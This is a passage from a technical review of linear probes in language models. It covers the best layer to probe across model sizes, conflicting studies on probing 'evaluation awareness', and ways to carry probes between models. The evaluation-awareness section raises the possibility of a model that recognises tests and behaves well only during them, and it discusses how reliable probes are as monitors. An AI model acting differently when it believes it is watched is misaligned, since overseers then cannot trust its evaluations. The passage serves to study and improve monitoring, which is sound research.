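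They also measured difficulty independently, by how accurately Llama 3 8B answered the questions when asked directly, and the results do not always match their classification. CommonClaim, a set of common-knowledge statements, was the third hardest by this measure, with an accuracy of 56%, yet they classed it as easy because probe accuracy was high from the first layer. In Llama-2 7B, first-layer probe accuracy was 0.740, but the F1 score, which rewards finding the positive examples, was 0.031 because the probe labelled nearly everything with the more common answer. The probe's AUROC rose from 0.617 at the first layer to 0.738 at half depth, so the concept was easier to decode there.

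The peak layer also doesn't always fit the theory that simpler concepts peak at earlier layers. In Llama-2 7B, the probe for film review sentiment, supposedly the simpler concept, has its highest AUROC (0.984) at the last layer, while the StrategyQA probe peaks at half depth (0.827) and falls to 0.744 by the last layer.

Probes may be able to detect concepts that depend on single words in the early layers. A probe for hateful tweets reached an AUROC of 0.814 at the first layer of Llama-2 7B, where the model has done little processing. Probes could not detect coin flips or counterfactual statements at that layer.

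### Do larger models reach the concept earlier?

Jin and colleagues also compared sizes and concluded that larger models "grasp the concepts earlier and better". They measured the converging point, the relative depth at which accuracy levels off, changing by less than 3% from one layer to the next. On datasets where accuracy rose a lot, larger models mostly converged earlier. But larger Qwen models converged later on coin flips, and the IMDb film reviews showed no steady pattern.

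This measure makes models with more layers appear to converge earlier. Suppose accuracy rises in equal steps from 0.50 to 0.90 over the first half of the network and then stays flat. In a 24-layer model, each step is about 0.033, which is more than 3% of the current accuracy until the rise ends, so the converging point is layer 13, or 54% of depth. In a 40-layer model, each step is 0.02, which drops below 3% of the current accuracy at layer 10, or 25% of depth. The deeper model appears to converge about twice as early, even though the two curves are identical when plotted against relative depth. Llama-2 13B has 40 layers against 32 in the 7B model, and Qwen-14B has 40 against 24 in the two smallest Qwen models.

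Comparing scores at fixed relative depths avoids the problem. These are the AUROCs for Llama-2.

| Concept | 7B, quarter depth | 13B, quarter depth | 7B, half depth | 13B, half depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.978 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Counterfactual statements | 0.754 | 0.859 | 0.894 | 0.897 |
| StrategyQA | 0.712 | 0.732 | 0.827 | 0.844 |
| Film-review sentiment | 0.913 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.984 |
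| Sarcasm | 0.961 | 0.972 | 0.976 | 0.983 |
| Coin flips | 0.612 | 0.590 | 0.977 | 0.886 |

At a quarter of depth, the 13B model is ahead on every concept except coin flips. Its largest lead is 0.105, on counterfactual statements, and this shrinks to 0.003 by half depth. This gives some support to the claim that concepts become readable at a smaller fraction of depth in larger models. The difference is bigger between Qwen-1.8B and Qwen-14B, whose AUROCs for cities at a quarter of depth are 0.626 and 0.945.

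The choice of score also affects this comparison. At a quarter of the model's depth, the sentiment probe's accuracy is 0.513 in the 7B model and 0.930 in the 13B model. The AUROCs show that the 7B probe's accuracy is low because its threshold was badly placed, not because the model doesn't yet represent sentiment at that depth.

A quarter of depth is 8 layers in Llama-2 7B and 10 in the 13B model, so the same relative depth allows more computation in the larger model. Perhaps a concept takes a roughly fixed number of layers to compute and then stays readable through most of the remaining layers. If so, the plateau would start at a smaller fraction of depth in deeper models, while the peak could be anywhere on it. The two Llama-2 models are too similar in depth to test this. A better test would compare the first layer with near-peak accuracy, in both absolute and relative terms, across a family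 with a wide range of layer counts, such as Qwen2.5.

### Properties that are readable from the start

For some properties of words, the distinction between relative and absolute depth hardly matters. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 models with 110 million to 8 billion parameters, including GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, in up to six languages. One set of probes predicted a word's dictionary form, so "walk" and "walked" had the same label. Another predicted its inflection, so "walked" and "jumped" shared a label. Both used the activations at the word itself.

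Linear probes for a word's dictionary form were most accurate in the first few layers, usually between 0.8 and 1.0, and less accurate in later ones. In DeBERTa-v3-Large, accuracy fell from 0.9 to 0.3. Probes with a hidden layer lost less accuracy, so the later activations still contained much of the information in a form that a linear probe couldn't use. Linear probe accuracy for inflection stayed between about 0.9 and 1.0 at every layer, though it was somewhat lower for Turkish.

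These patterns held in both small and large models, but they don't help decide between the rules for choosing a layer. When the best layer is at the very start of the network, it has the same layer number and almost the same relative depth in every model. A property that is equally readable at every layer has no meaningful best layer.

These results do show that the best relative depth depends on the concept. Probing two thirds of the way through the model works well for truth at the end of a statement, but would work poorly for a word's identity. The choice of token may explain part of this difference. A word's own token starts out with information about that word, whereas attention has to bring the facts in a statement to its last token. Wu and Wei's probe reads a token after the statement, which could make accuracy peak at an even later layer.

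### The readout also changes the answer

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) compares two ways of reading the next token from Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers. The logit lens applies the model's output head directly to an earlier layer's activation and checks whether the correct token scores highest. The other method first passes the activation through a small trained network. For sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday", the method with the trained network got the next item right 91% of the time at layer 5. The logit lens got none right through layer 15, reached 60% at layer 20 and peaked at layer 24.

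Billa tested four models from different families on five tasks, and the logit-lens peaks were all in the last quarter of the network. This makes sense because the output head is built to read the final activation. A linear probe trained on labels can use directions that the output head doesn't use, so it can succeed at earlier layers. Comparing a logit-lens peak in a small model with a linear-probe peak in a large one would therefore produce a shift in peak depth unrelated to model size.

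Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, probed eight outputs inside each layer, including those of the attention part, the MLP and the normalisation steps that rescale the input to each. They used nine language models with 1B to 12B parameters, averaged the activations over all the tokens in a text, and trained linear probes for 24 classification tasks in 31 languages.

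The best place to probe was almost always the normalisation step just before the MLP. The best depth was around 70% in Qwen3 and near 50% in Llama 3 and Gemma 3, and it stayed between 50% and 70% across model sizes. The Qwen3 figure matches the one for truth in Qwen2.5, but this may be a coincidence. For true answers in Qwen3.5-9B, Sadeghi and Becker found the best layer at 50% of depth.

Odonnat and colleagues fixed the location at this normalisation step and 60% of depth for all nine models. In each model, average accuracy there was within 0.7 percentage points of the best location's. The fixed location recovered 86% of the possible improvement over the last layer, while choosing the best residual stream layer for each model recovered only 39%. So switching from the residual stream to another part of the layer helped more than adjusting the depth for each model. They chose the fixed location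 using results from the same models, which probably makes its accuracy look slightly higher than it would be on new ones.

On these tasks, the advantage of a middle layer grew with model size. Probing at 60% of depth instead of at the last layer of the residual stream changed accuracy by −1.1 points in the 1B Llama 3 model, +0.8 in the 3B model and +1.3 in the 8B model. The absolute advantage shrank in Wu and Wei's sweep, but their probes were approaching a perfect score, while accuracy on these tasks was only 55% to 65%. Neither study suggests that the last layer becomes a safe choice in larger models.

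### Vision models

Odonnat and colleagues tested 15 image models, ranging from 22 million to 7 billion parameters, on 18 datasets. Probing at the best location beat probing the last layer of the residual stream by up to 10 percentage points, and model size had no significant effect on the improvement.

The improvement did depend on how unfamiliar the images were. It was largest on the datasets where ordinary last-layer probes did worst, with a rank correlation of 0.87. It was smaller in model families trained on more data. Choosing the best location cut the error by an average of 15.7% in ViT, the family with the least pre-training, and 7.6% in DINOv3, the family with the most. These families differ in many other ways, so the link to training data is only suggestive.

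In one experiment, researchers trained probes on clean photographs and tested them on blurred or noisy copies. The best layer moved earlier as the blur or noise increased. The best layer therefore depends partly on the test data, and a layer that is best on clean examples may not be best for a monitor that has to handle unusual inputs.

### Three rules for choosing a layer

Using the same absolute layer at every model size is the worst of the obvious rules. Layer 16 is the best layer for truth in Qwen2.5-0.5B, but it is at 33% of depth in the 14B model and 20% in the 72B model. Both are well before the peak, on the side where choosing the wrong layer reduces accuracy most. Counting back from the end doesn't work either, because the best layer is 8 to 10 layers from the end in the four smaller models and 16 to 19 in the three larger ones.

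Keeping the same relative depth works much better. It closely predicts the best layer in Qwen2.5 models up to 32B, and in two separate studies, fixed depths of 44% and 60% performed nearly as well as the best layer. The difference between those depths also suggests that no single depth suits every purpose. The studies probed different concepts, token positions and parts of the layer, and each depth did well mainly because performance varied little at nearby depths.

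Choosing the depth by concept makes sense in principle, because word identity is most readable near the start, unlike truth. Choo and colleagues' two equally accurate probes in Llama 3.1 8B also worked best at different layers, 14 and 7. But a general ranking from simple, shallow concepts to complex, deep ones is too unreliable to use. The ranking changes with the score used and with how location is summarized, and truth alone peaks from 44% to 80% of depth, depending on the model and dataset.

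The most defensible approach combines the last two rules. It starts by measuring the best layer's relative depth on a smaller model of the same family, with the same concept, token position and type of probe. It then tests a few layers around that depth on the larger model, including some later ones. For truth in Qwen2.5, probes at 60%, 70% and 80% of depth would have come within about two layers of the peak at every size. A small model's relative depth could still mislead if the best layer shifts steadily with size. One set of results on evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested) suggests such a shift, from late layers to early ones.

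## Evaluation awareness: two studies with the same probe and opposite results

Evaluation awareness matters for safety because a model that recognises tests and behaves well only during them would look safer than it is. Probe studies measure only how well a linear probe distinguishes evaluation prompts from prompts that ordinary users might send.

Two studies applied nearly the same probe to models of many sizes. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, concluded that evaluation awareness grows with model size as a power law and is usually easiest to read in early-to-middle layers. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, found no such growth, and the best layer to probe shifted from late in small models to early in large ones. The studies'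 measurements conflict less than their conclusions, and it is doubtful how much of what the probe detects in either study is related to testing.

### One direction from 203 questions

The probing method comes from *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, in which Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) studied a single model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They used 203 questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?", with the options (A) Yes and (B) No. They gave the model each question twice, once followed by the letter for "test" and once by the letter for "deployment", and recorded the activation at that letter. At each layer, the probe is a mean-difference direction, v, which points from "deployment" towards "test" and has length 1.

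They then scored 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, a benchmark of what models know about themselves and their circumstances. Half the prompts are labelled as tests and half as deployment. A prompt's score averages over all its tokens:

score = average over tokens of (v · h)

The best layer was 23 of 80, with an AUROC of 0.816. A random direction scored 0.517, prompt length 0.584 and the number of special characters 0.598.

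The probe's direction doesn't depend on any prompts from the benchmark, so the probe has to generalize from questions about testing to prompts that mostly don't mention it, and from one answer letter to the average of a whole prompt. Nguyen and colleagues built another probe the same way from questions about whether simple factual statements are true. Those questions have nothing to do with testing, yet the probe reached 0.795, also at layer 23. Much of the 0.816 may therefore come from something the two sets of questions share, such as the contrast between yes and no.

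### A power law across four families

Chaudhary and colleagues report results for 15 models with 0.27B to 70B parameters. They name ten outside the Qwen family: five sizes of Gemma 3, two each of Phi-3 and Llama 3.1, and GPT-OSS-20B. The other five are presumably the Qwen2.5 models that they ran but left out of the main analysis.

Their score is the distance of AUROC from 0.5 at each model's best layer. It rises with model size along a smoothed trend line, for which they give no exponent. A power law in this score can't continue for long, because the score can't exceed 0.5 and an AUROC of 0.816 already gives 0.316.

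The main exception to the pattern in the best layer to probe was Gemma-3-27B, where the probe peaked at layer 3. Chaudhary and colleagues also tried three chat templates on GPT-OSS-20B, and the default one gave a substantially higher peak than the other two, so changing the template alone can move a model's point on the trend line.

### A late-to-early shift

Manek probed 11 models and also asked each one directly whether a prompt came from an evaluation or from deployment.

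| Model | AUROC at the best layer | Relative depth of the best layer | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.711 | 33% | 0.560 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.791 | 96% | 0.492 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.792 | 97% | 0.475 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.690 | 56% | 0.590 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.754 | 2% | 0.615 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.730 | 3% | 0.588 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 88% | 0.770 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 98% | 0.610 |
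| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 30% | 0.507 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 38% | 0.508 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 43% | 0.515 |

In Qwen2.5, AUROC has almost no correlation with the logarithm of model size (−0.12). In Gemma 2, it falls with each increase in size. With 200 prompts of each kind, an AUROC near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.024, so the drop from 3B to 7B in Qwen2.5 and the decline in Gemma 2 are too large to be explained by the choice of test prompts. The difference between the 14B and 32B models could be due to that choice.

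The best layer for probing evaluation awareness follows a very different pattern from the best layer for truth, which stayed between 64% and 80% of depth in the same Qwen2.5 family. But "late to early" describes only part of the table. Probe accuracy peaks a third of the way up the smallest Qwen2.5 model, and the best layer in Gemma 2 moves slightly later before it moves earlier.

Manek also checked whether the models had memorised the benchmark. Given the first 60% of a question, no model produced a continuation much like the real one; average overlap scores ranged from 0.114 to 0.158, where 1 would be a perfect match. All 11 models also found the benchmark's text harder to predict than other text from the same dataset, by a factor of 1.18 to 6.3. The overlap result is decent evidence against word-for-word memorisation. The prediction result is weaker evidence, since one set of texts may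 be easier to predict regardless of memorisation, and Manek notes that the two sets share some questions.

### Where the disagreement comes from

Chaudhary and colleagues' main analysis and Manek's study have no models in common. Both studies did test Qwen2.5, and their results for that family agree. In an appendix, Chaudhary and colleagues report that Qwen2.5 shows no increase with size and that its best layers tend to be late. But they also found that Qwen2.5-32B peaks at layer 2, which matches Manek's figure of 3% depth.

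They excluded Qwen because of these anomalous patterns, citing reports that Qwen models had seen benchmark data in training. But excluding a family partly because it doesn't follow the trend makes the trend look more general than it is. The reports also concern other benchmarks, and it isn't clear why contamination would stop the probe's score from rising with size.

Gemma 3 is the only family with more than two sizes in the main analysis, so it is the only one where a dip like the one at Qwen2.5-7B could have appeared. For the other families, the curve depends on comparing one developer's small models with another's large ones.

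The two studies score layers differently, which can change both the reported accuracy and the best layer. Chaudhary and colleagues use the AUROC's distance from 0.5, so 0.20 counts the same as 0.80, whereas Manek takes the highest AUROC over the layers. If a model had an AUROC of 0.20 at layer 5 and 0.75 at layer 40, Chaudhary and colleagues would choose layer 5 and Manek would choose layer 40.

Some layers probably do have an AUROC below 0.5. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) used the same method on about 35 models in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*. In the post-trained Gemma 3 4B, the best layer has an AUROC of 0.755 but the average over layers is 0.465, which means many layers must be below 0.5.

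The sign is also odd because Manek's direction points from "deployment" towards "test", but the AUROC counts deployment prompts as the positive class. Taken literally, a high AUROC means that deployment prompts lie further towards "test" than the test prompts do. Manek reasonably cautions against giving the sign any meaning, because the direction comes from answer letters and the scores from whole prompts. A high AUROC therefore shows only that the two sets of prompts differ along this direction, and is not evidence that the model regards a prompt as a test.

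The two studies also prompted their models differently. *Hidden Evaluation Awareness*, an unsigned blog post that reruns the probe on Gemma models, points out that Nguyen and colleagues told the model to guess between testing and deployment when they built the direction, but not when they scored the benchmark. Chaudhary and colleagues gave the instruction both times. Adding the instruction when building the direction substantially raised AUROC in Gemma 3 4B and moved the best layer from the first layer to a late one, but it lowered AUROC in the 1B model.

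### Whether the early peaks come from single words

Manek suggests that large models may represent the evaluation context more abstractly, as a property of the whole prompt that is available from early layers. The location of the peaks makes this unlikely. In the 48-layer Qwen2.5-14B, the peak is at 2.1% depth, which is layer 1. Manek says that layers are counted from 1 and that the activations come from before each layer's attention step. If so, the peak is at the token embedding (each token's starting vector), before the model has processed any context.

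A score at that point can depend only on which tokens a prompt contains. Each token has the same vector wherever it appears, so averaging v · *h* over the prompt is the same as giving each token a fixed weight and averaging the weights.

The probe's direction would also have nothing to do with testing. At the embedding, the activation at the answer letter is just the vector for A or B, whatever the question was. Nguyen and colleagues balanced the letters, so A means "test" about as often as B does. With exact balance, the difference between the two averages would be zero. With 203 questions, the closest possible split is 102 to 101, which leaves 1/203 of the difference between the vectors for A and B. The probe would be this remainder scaled up to length 1.

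However, the layer numbering may be off by one. The best layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 2 9B work out to 27 of 28, 35 of 36 and 41 of 42. If Manek counted from 1, these three models peak at the second-to-last layer and no model peaks at the last. If Manek counted from 0, all three peak at the last layer, which seems more natural. Nayan and colleagues' results also suggest that Manek counted from 0. They list Llama 3.2 1B as having 15 layers, which is its last layer's number when counting from 0, and their best layers for the two post-trained Llama 3.2 models, 6 and 12, match Manek's. Manek has released the code, so this should be easy to check.

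With layers counted from 0, the peak comes after one layer in the 14B model and after two in the 32B model. By then, attention has mixed in information from earlier words once or twice, which is enough to pick up short phrases and formatting but probably not to identify what kind of situation a prompt comes from. The inference that the early peaks mostly reflect word cues therefore still holds, but the change in numbering weakens it.

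Two studies found a peak at layer 2 of Qwen2.5-32B, so early peaks in large models are at least repeatable. But they might appear because the probe fails in later layers, rather than because anything new happens in early ones. The 14B and 32B models both have a lower AUROC than the 3B model. If a direction built at answer letters transfers poorly to whole prompts in the later layers of large models, even a modest word-level signal in the early layers would produce the peak.

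### The same probe in a third study

Nayan and colleagues' results allow a direct check on four of Manek's models.

| Post-trained model | AUROC, Manek | AUROC, Nayan and colleagues | Best layer, Manek | Best layer, Nayan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.860 | 6 | 6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.696 | 12 | 12 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.687 | 23 | 22 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.707 | 41 | 4 |

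The two studies' Llama results match almost perfectly. In Gemma 2, the 9B model has the lower AUROC in Manek's study but the higher one in Nayan and colleagues' study, and the two studies find its best layer at opposite ends of the network. The decline with size in Gemma 2 therefore needs replication before anyone relies on it.

In Qwen2, the predecessor of Qwen2.5, the best layer of the post-trained models moves the opposite way, from layer 9 of 24 at 0.5B to layer 23 of 28 at 7B. The best layer can also move when the model's size stays the same and only a setting changes. Turning on Qwen3's option to reason before answering moved the best layer of the 14B model from 33 to 6, out of 40, while AUROC rose only from 0.684 to 0.696. The same option didn't change the best layer of the 0.6B model.

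Other results from Nayan and colleagues suggest that AUROC rises with model size. In the post-trained Gemma 3 models, it is 0.680 at 1B, 0.755 at 4B and 0.810 at 12B, which fits Chaudhary and colleagues' trend for that family. The base models don't show the same trend, as their AUROCs are 0.761, 0.773 and 0.696. The post-trained models don't show it either when the test prompts come from a dataset that separates a prompt's format from its purpose. Their AUROCs are then 0.745, 0.673 and 0.728, and the best layer moves from early to late, from layer 8 at 1B to the last layer at 4B and 12B. The only clear upward trend within a family therefore depends on both post-training and the choice of test prompts.

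### What models answer when asked

In Manek's table, the probe usually does better than the model's own answer. Llama 3.2 1B has the highest AUROC, 0.873, but its answers are right 50.8% of the time, and only 60% of them could be scored. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the two with the best probes also give the least accurate answers. Gemma 2 2B is the exception, with an accuracy of 77%.

These comparisons may exaggerate the gap, because accuracy falls when a model leans towards one answer and AUROC doesn't. Nayan and colleagues avoided this by computing AUROC for the models' answers too, though they used chat transcripts instead of the benchmark prompts. Gemma 2 27B, which was near chance in Manek's test, had an AUROC of 0.693 in theirs.

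By that measure, answers improve slowly, by about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in parameters. Post-training adds 0.05 to 0.17 within a family. Across models, the answers' AUROC is nearly uncorrelated with the probe's (rank correlation −0.11), but the two were measured on different prompts, which would weaken any real correlation.

Models also rarely mention that they might be in a test. In *Hidden Evaluation Awareness*, a logistic regression probe on Gemma 4 31B classified 173 of the 200 test prompts as tests. When the model answered those 173 prompts normally, its reasoning or reply suggested in only 11 cases that it suspected a test. The probe may be responding to wording that the model doesn't associate with testing, so this result doesn't show that the model recognised the other 162 prompts as tests without saying so.

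There is some evidence that the direction affects behaviour. When Nayan and colleagues added it at three layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC of the model's answers about transcripts fell from 0.676 to 0.552, while a random direction had almost no effect. Adding it at a single layer in three other models changed AUROC by at most 0.017.

### An experiment that would decide

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separates format from purpose using four kinds of prompt: benchmark questions, ordinary user requests, user requests rewritten as benchmark questions, and conversational prompts taken from a test of dialogue. Devbunova first trained a logistic regression probe on Llama 3.1 8B in the usual way, to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary requests. At layer 24, this probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten requests as tests, but none of the conversational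 test prompts. After training on all four kinds, it misclassified 7.2% of the rewritten requests and classified every conversational test prompt correctly.

The results were much the same at every layer reported, from 8 to 31, so a probe can rely on format deep in the network as well as near the start. The retrained probe's success is less certain because all the conversational test prompts came from one dataset, which the probe may have learned to recognise.

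Repeating this design across the post-trained Qwen2.5 models would address both disputes. Researchers would need several sources for each kind of prompt, with some held out for testing, and would train and score the probe at the same token. They would report the probe's AUROC at every layer, starting from the embedding and keeping its sign, alongside the AUROC of a classifier given only the words. Manek's shift would be real if the best layer still moved towards the start in the 14B and 32B models on prompts that can't be classified by words and format alone. If the early peak disappeared, it would have come from word cues. The same runs would show whether accuracy rises with size once those cues are removed.

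An easier test, which needs no new data, is to shuffle the tokens within each benchmark prompt. This would leave the average score at the embedding unchanged, and a score based on single words would change only a little after one or two layers. If Qwen2.5-14B kept most of its 0.754 on shuffled prompts, its early peak would have little to do with recognising a test.

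## How a direction can be carried between models of different width

The studies described so far trained a new probe on every model. Alpman and Altun (2026) point out in *Train Once, Transfer Where?* that this is usually better than converting an old probe when the labelled texts are still available, because training a linear probe takes little compute. But a developer may have deleted the texts, or privacy rules may keep them from leaving the place where the first probe was trained. The developer can then convert the old probe using a map between the two models' activation spaces, and fitting this map requires no labels.

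Below, A is the source model, on which the probe was trained, and B is the target model, which needs one.

### Fitting an affine map

An affine map multiplies an activation by a matrix and adds a constant vector:

h_A ≈ M · h_B + b

To fit it, researchers run both models on the same text, chosen without regard to the concept, and record a pair of activations at each matching position. Sadeghi and Becker used 6,400 Wikipedia sentences, each once in full and once cut off halfway, and took the activation at the last token. Their three models come from different families and split text into tokens differently, so the end of the text is a natural place to match them. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used pairs of models from the same family, which share a tokenizer, so the researchers could match activations at every ordinary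 token of 180,000 web texts.

Each row of M is a separate linear regression that predicts one entry of h_A from all the entries of h_B. Carrying a last-token probe from Qwen2.5-0.5B to the 72B model would take 896 rows of 8,192 weights, or about 7.3 million in total. With fewer than 8,192 pairs of activations, ordinary least squares could typically match the training data exactly and still predict badly on new text. Ridge regression reduces this risk by penalising large weights. It minimises

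sum over texts of ‖h_A − M · h_B − b‖² + α‖M‖²

where ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of M. Researchers usually choose the penalty strength, α, that gives the best predictions on held-out neutral text.

The penalty shrinks weights most along the directions in which the target's activations vary least. If the activations have a total squared variation of *s* along a principal direction, ridge regression multiplies the least-squares weight on that direction by *s*/(*s* + α). With α = 100, a direction with *s* = 900 keeps 90% of its weight, while one with *s* = 25 keeps 20%.

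Ridge regression shrinks low-variance directions the most, which is sensible for predicting neutral text, but the concept a probe detects may lie along one of those directions. In Alpman and Altun's maps, fitted on 20,000 sentences, ridge regression shrank the lowest-variance quarter of directions about seven times as much as the highest-variance quarter. The highest-variance quarter held 97.3% of the variance in the neutral text, but 39.6% of the squared length of the target model's own probe for the difficulty of maths problems lay outside it. So one map can predict neutral text better than another but carry a probe worse.

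The researcher also has to choose a layer in each model. Sadeghi and Becker used the layer at 44% of depth in both. Chen and colleagues fixed a layer in the smaller model and chose the layer in the larger one whose activations correlated best with that layer's. This matched the layer at 77% of depth in Gemma 2 2B with the one at 79% in Gemma 2 9B, but the layer at 50% in Pythia 70M with the one at 33% in Pythia 160M. The same relative depth is a reasonable first guess, but not always the closest match.

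### One rule for probes and another for steering vectors

Substituting the map into the source probe's score gives

w · h_A ≈ w · (M · h_B + b) = (Mᵀw) · h_B + w · b

Here Mᵀ is the transpose of M, which is M with its rows and columns swapped. The transferred probe is Mᵀw, which has one weight for each entry of the target's activations. Moving a probe from A to B therefore uses the transpose of the map from B to A. The last term is the same for every input, so it can't change the AUROC, but the developer may need to set a new threshold.

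For example, suppose that the source has two-entry activations and the target has three-entry ones, and that

- M has rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 0), and b is zero
- the source probe is w = (1, 1)

The transferred probe is Mᵀw = (1, 2, 1). We can check it on the target activation (1, 2, 3). M maps this activation to (4, 4), which gets a score of 8 from the source probe. The transferred probe gives the same score directly from the target activation, since 1 + 4 + 3 = 8.

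A steering vector is a displacement, δ, that researchers add to an activation. It needs a forward map from A to B:

h_B ≈ F · h_A + c

Moving h_A by δ changes the right-hand side from F · h_A + c to F · (h_A + δ) + c, a difference of F · δ because the constant c cancels. If F has rows (0.5, 0), (0, 0.5) and (0.5, 0), the displacement (1, 1) becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5).

So the source vector (1, 1) becomes (1, 2, 1) as a probe and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) as a steering vector. These results are consistent because adding the steering vector raises the probe's score by the same amount in both models. The increase is (1, 1) · (1, 1) = 2 in the source and (1, 2, 1) · (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) = 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 2 in the target.

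The two rules can give very different directions when the target model scales some entries differently. Suppose B stores the same two numbers as A, with the second multiplied by 100. A probe that weights both numbers equally in A must give the second a weight of 0.01 in B, while a displacement that moves both by 1 in A must move the second by 100 in B. The directions, (1, 0.01) and (1, 100), are nearly perpendicular. Using the wrong rule can ruin a transfer even between models that contain the same information. Sadeghi and Becker found that probes carried into Gemma by the steering rule kept almost none of their accuracy.

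In this example, going from A to B with F and back with M returns every activation unchanged, but going from B to A and back can change the activation. The target activation (1, 2, 3) becomes (4, 4) and returns as (2, 2, 2), because the two entries in the source don't preserve the difference between the first and third entries in the target. No pair of maps between spaces of different widths can avoid this loss in general. Even at equal widths, two separately fitted regressions are inverses of each other only if the fit is perfect. With one number per model and a correlation of *r*, the slopes of the two least-squares regressions multiply to *r*², whereas the slopes of inverse maps would multiply to 1.

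Chen and colleagues reduced the problem by training both maps together and adding a penalty when mapping an activation to the other model's width and back did not recover the original. With these maps, converting GPT-2 medium's activations to the small model's width and back raised its next-token loss by only 1.4%. Converting Gemma 2 9B's activations to the 2B model's width and back raised its loss by 13%.

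Width also limits which probes a transfer can produce. Every probe carried from Qwen2.5-0.5B to the 72B model would be a weighted sum of the 896 rows of M, so it would lie in a subspace of at most 896 dimensions within the larger model's 8,192-dimensional activation space. Those rows are the directions that help predict the smaller model's activations. If the larger model had a better representation of truth outside that subspace, only a probe trained on the larger model could use it.

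The neutral text must also resemble what the probe will read. Chen and colleagues left special tokens out of their training data and suspect this is why steering vectors computed at the end of chat-formatted prompts transferred poorly. Wu and Wei's last-token probe reads a newline in the chat template, so a map for it should be fitted on text in the same template.

### Rotations

A rotation is a more restricted map that can turn the activation space but not stretch it. The orthogonal Procrustes method subtracts each model's average activation, then finds the rotation or reflection that brings the two sets of activations closest together. If the widths differ, it fits the smaller space inside the larger one without changing the smaller space's lengths or angles. There is no penalty strength to choose. Because the transpose of a rotation reverses it, the rules for probes and steering vectors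 give the same result.

Alpman and Altun fitted rotations on 600 unlabelled sentences from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. Once the average is subtracted, the vectors for 600 sentences span at most 599 dimensions, so each rotation discards any part of a probe outside those dimensions. More sentences, or more varied ones, would cover more of the space.

The method assumes that the two models arrange their activations in roughly the same shape. Unlike an affine map, it can't correct a difference like the hundredfold stretch above. But it doesn't shrink low-variance directions the way ridge regression does. In Alpman and Altun's comparison, rotations carried probes better even though they predicted the neutral activations less well.

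### Maps between vocabularies

Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, fitted a matrix that converts one model's vectors into another's, using only the two models' weights, so neither model had to be run on text. Their method, EMB2EMB, takes the vectors for 100,000 tokens from each model's output head and fits the matrix by least squares. They then apply the matrix to a steering vector from a hidden layer of the source model. The models must share a vocabulary so that each token has a vector in both.

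The method also assumes that the two output heads arrange tokens similarly. Lee and colleagues tested this by computing the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) for every pair among 20,000 tokens in each model and correlating the results between models. The correlations were high within the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families but low in Gemma 2, so models can share a family and a vocabulary without arranging tokens similarly.

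A less obvious assumption is that a map derived from the output head also works in hidden layers. Lee and colleagues argue that, because layers only add to the residual stream, part of a vector added early should remain at the output head. The assumption is more plausible for steering towards particular words than for probing. A linear probe can use directions that have little effect on the next token, and token vectors may be a poor guide to how those directions correspond between models.

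### Relative representations

Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication*, avoided fitting a map altogether. They described each activation by its cosine similarity to the activations of a fixed set of examples, called anchors. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, applied the idea to language model probes, using the angle itself:

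r(x) = [angle between h(x) and h(a₁), …, angle between h(x) and h(aₖ)]

Suppose an activation is (1, 0) and two anchors are at (1, 1) and (0, 1). The activation's angles to the anchors are 45 and 90 degrees. Rotating the whole space by 90 degrees moves the activation to (0, 1) and the anchors to (−1, 1) and (−1, 0), but the angles stay the same. Describing an activation by these angles also takes one number per anchor, whatever the model's width. With 300 anchors, a probe trained on the source model's angles has 300 weights and works on the target model without conversion.

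Bakker and Louizos used 300 or 600 anchors, depending on the task. Setting up a new model takes one pass over the anchors, with no labels needed. Their main version joins the activations from all layers into one long vector before measuring angles, so there is no need to match layers between models. With 300 anchors, this would reduce 21,504 numbers in the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 655,360 in the largest to 300 angles each.

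The method can't convert an existing probe, because the source probe has to be trained on angles. It also requires the developer to keep the anchor texts. Bakker and Louizos drew theirs from the task's training data, which wouldn't work for a developer who had to delete that data. Angles also depend on where zero is, so adding a constant vector to every activation in one model would change its angles. Subtracting each model's average activation on the anchors removes such a shift.

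The choice of anchors also matters, because two activations that differ only in a direction perpendicular to every anchor can have identical angles to the anchors, and no probe using those angles could then tell them apart. Moschella and colleagues left open the question of which set of anchors is best.

### Retention

To measure how well a transfer worked, Sadeghi and Becker compare the transferred probe with one trained on the target. Their measure, retention, divides the transferred probe's margin over chance by that of the target's own probe:

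retention = (AUROC of transferred probe − 0.5) / (AUROC of target's own probe − 0.5)

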